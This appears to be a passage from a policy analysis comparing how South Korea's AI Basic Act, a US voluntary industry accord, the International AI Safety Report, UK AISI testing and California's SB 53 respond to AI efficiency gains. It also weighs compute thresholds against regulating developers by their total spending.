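South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first, though the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of "high-performance" AI may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life cycle, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

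The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a broad impact on fundamental rights as conditions alongside compute. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* presents the conditions as cumulative. If a system has to meet all of them, the law can exempt a large but outdated model, which the American laws can't do. Like those laws, though, it would miss an efficient model that fails the compute condition, however advanced the model is.

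The Korean government can change the details of its AI rules more easily than an American state can. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the hierarchy in the draft package of September 2025, with the Act at the top, then the decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The draft put the compute threshold in the decree and let the minister set further criteria by public notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the ministry proposed amendments to the decree on 21 May 2026 and planned for them to take effect on 21 July. Those amendments dealt with matters such as public procurement, but a new compute threshold could presumably follow the same two-month schedule.

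The draft guidelines also covered how to measure cumulative compute, which the American laws leave open. Baker Botts lists three approaches, which are theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs. The choice could matter for RL because a formula based on the tokens a model trains on may leave out the failed attempts the model generated during training, while logs of how long the chips ran would include them.

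It is less clear whether the law would apply to a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, and a research model with no outside users may not affect anyone there. The minister can investigate, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Damage to a leading developer's reputation would matter far more to it than the fine.

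*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, criticises the Act's compute threshold as blunt and its reporting as heavy on process. It favours oversight based on performance. A new scaling law supports the criticism of the threshold, but performance tests would also have to keep up with new methods.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

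The accord names the companies it covers, so a signatory would remain covered even if it found a way to train its models with a tenth of the compute. But none of the accord's reported terms requires signatories to tell the government about such a discovery. An external auditor might learn of one and have nobody outside the company to report it to.

### Assessment without reporting duties

Governments can also follow scaling without making companies report anything. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together about a hundred experts with the backing of some 30 countries. Its interim edition, published in May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1, treated future progress mainly as a question of whether developers could keep scaling up training compute and data, and whether doing so would keep improving models.

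The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, discussed inference scaling as a new route to better performance, but writing ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3's results about two weeks later, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note saying that they were much stronger than those of earlier models and could affect the conclusions about risk. DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as the report.

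After that, the team decided one report a year was not enough and began publishing shorter "Key Updates" in between. The first, in October 2025, attributed recent gains mainly to training models to reason and using more compute at inference, rather than to larger models. A second, on safeguards, followed in November, and the next full edition came out in February 2026. A reader who relied on these documents would have learned of the new scaling laws within about four months of o1's release and had a settled account after thirteen months. The interim updates should shorten that delay but can't remove it, because the experts work mostly from published evidence and need time to agree.

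The UK's AISI has its own evidence because the leading developers let it test their models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of testing, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Repeating the same tests on each new model is a good way to notice an unannounced discovery, since the new model will perform above the old trend. The institute can then vary the token budget to see how much of the gain comes from inference, as it did in 2026.

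AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or impose safeguards, and it sees a training discovery only once there is a model to test. But it can change its tests in a week if it needs to, while a legislature may need two years to change a number in a law.

### How fast each design responds

As a rough comparison, a company might find a new method in January 2027, use it internally from March and release the model in October.

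| Route | Likely timing | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal-use summaries in California and New York | June 2027 | A summary of the risk, probably without the method |
| Testing before release, as in the UK | September or October 2027, if the company agrees | Measured capabilities |
| A change to South Korea's decree | About two months after the ministry proposes it | A new threshold |
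| A change to California's definition | January 2029 | A new threshold |

California's calendar makes it slow to change the law. The Department of Technology would make its next recommendations by 1 January 2028, the legislature would debate them that year, and an ordinary statute would take effect in January 2029. If efficiency tripled every year, it would have grown ninefold in the meantime, even without the discovery. A bill with an urgency clause could take effect sooner.

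Independent testing responds fastest to changes in what models can do and costs companies little, but it comes too late for safeguards that take a year to build. Officials can get much earlier notice only if companies must report the discovery itself, as in the EU, or if officials have some information about the models companies use internally. Both options require officials to hold secrets that others may want to steal. South Korea's decree is the quickest legal tool of the four, but a threshold that a ministry can change in two months is harder for companies to plan around.

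Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defends starting with transparency so that the state can gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. That is a fair reason to begin with light requirements, but California collects mostly incident reports and risk summaries. Legislators would learn from these that something had gone wrong or might go wrong, and little about how fast capabilities were about to grow.

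### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate the largest AI developers as companies. Coverage could depend on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. The company's duties would extend to its research, security and internal use of AI, whatever the size of any one training run.

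GPT-5 shows the advantage of basing thresholds on a company's total spending rather than on individual training runs. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger. Under a training-run threshold, OpenAI would have appeared to be moving away from the frontier. A company that discovers a more efficient method usually spends the savings on more research, so a threshold for total spending would still cover it without anyone updating the definition.

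Spending also does well on the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definitions. Under these criteria, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law applies, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute is simple and known before training, but outsiders can only estimate it. A benchmark score is easier to verify but is available only after training. A company knows its research budget in advance, and accountants can audit it, though they would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

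The main objection to a company spending threshold is that a discovery can help newcomers most. If a new method cuts the cost of a dangerous capability from $500 million to $50 million, a company far below any sensible threshold could afford it. The rule would also burden large firms that spend heavily on ordinary AI products, and it would not specify which of a company's models need full evaluations.

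SB 53 already combines the two approaches, but it narrows its reach by imposing the full duties only on developers that have both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue. This leaves out a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, and a rich company whose methods are efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. Replacing revenue with research spending would close the gap for the laboratory. To close it for the company, the law could cover any company above the spending threshold, and separately any model from a smaller developer that matches the frontier in tests. The state would then have to pay for those tests and repeat them as methods improve.
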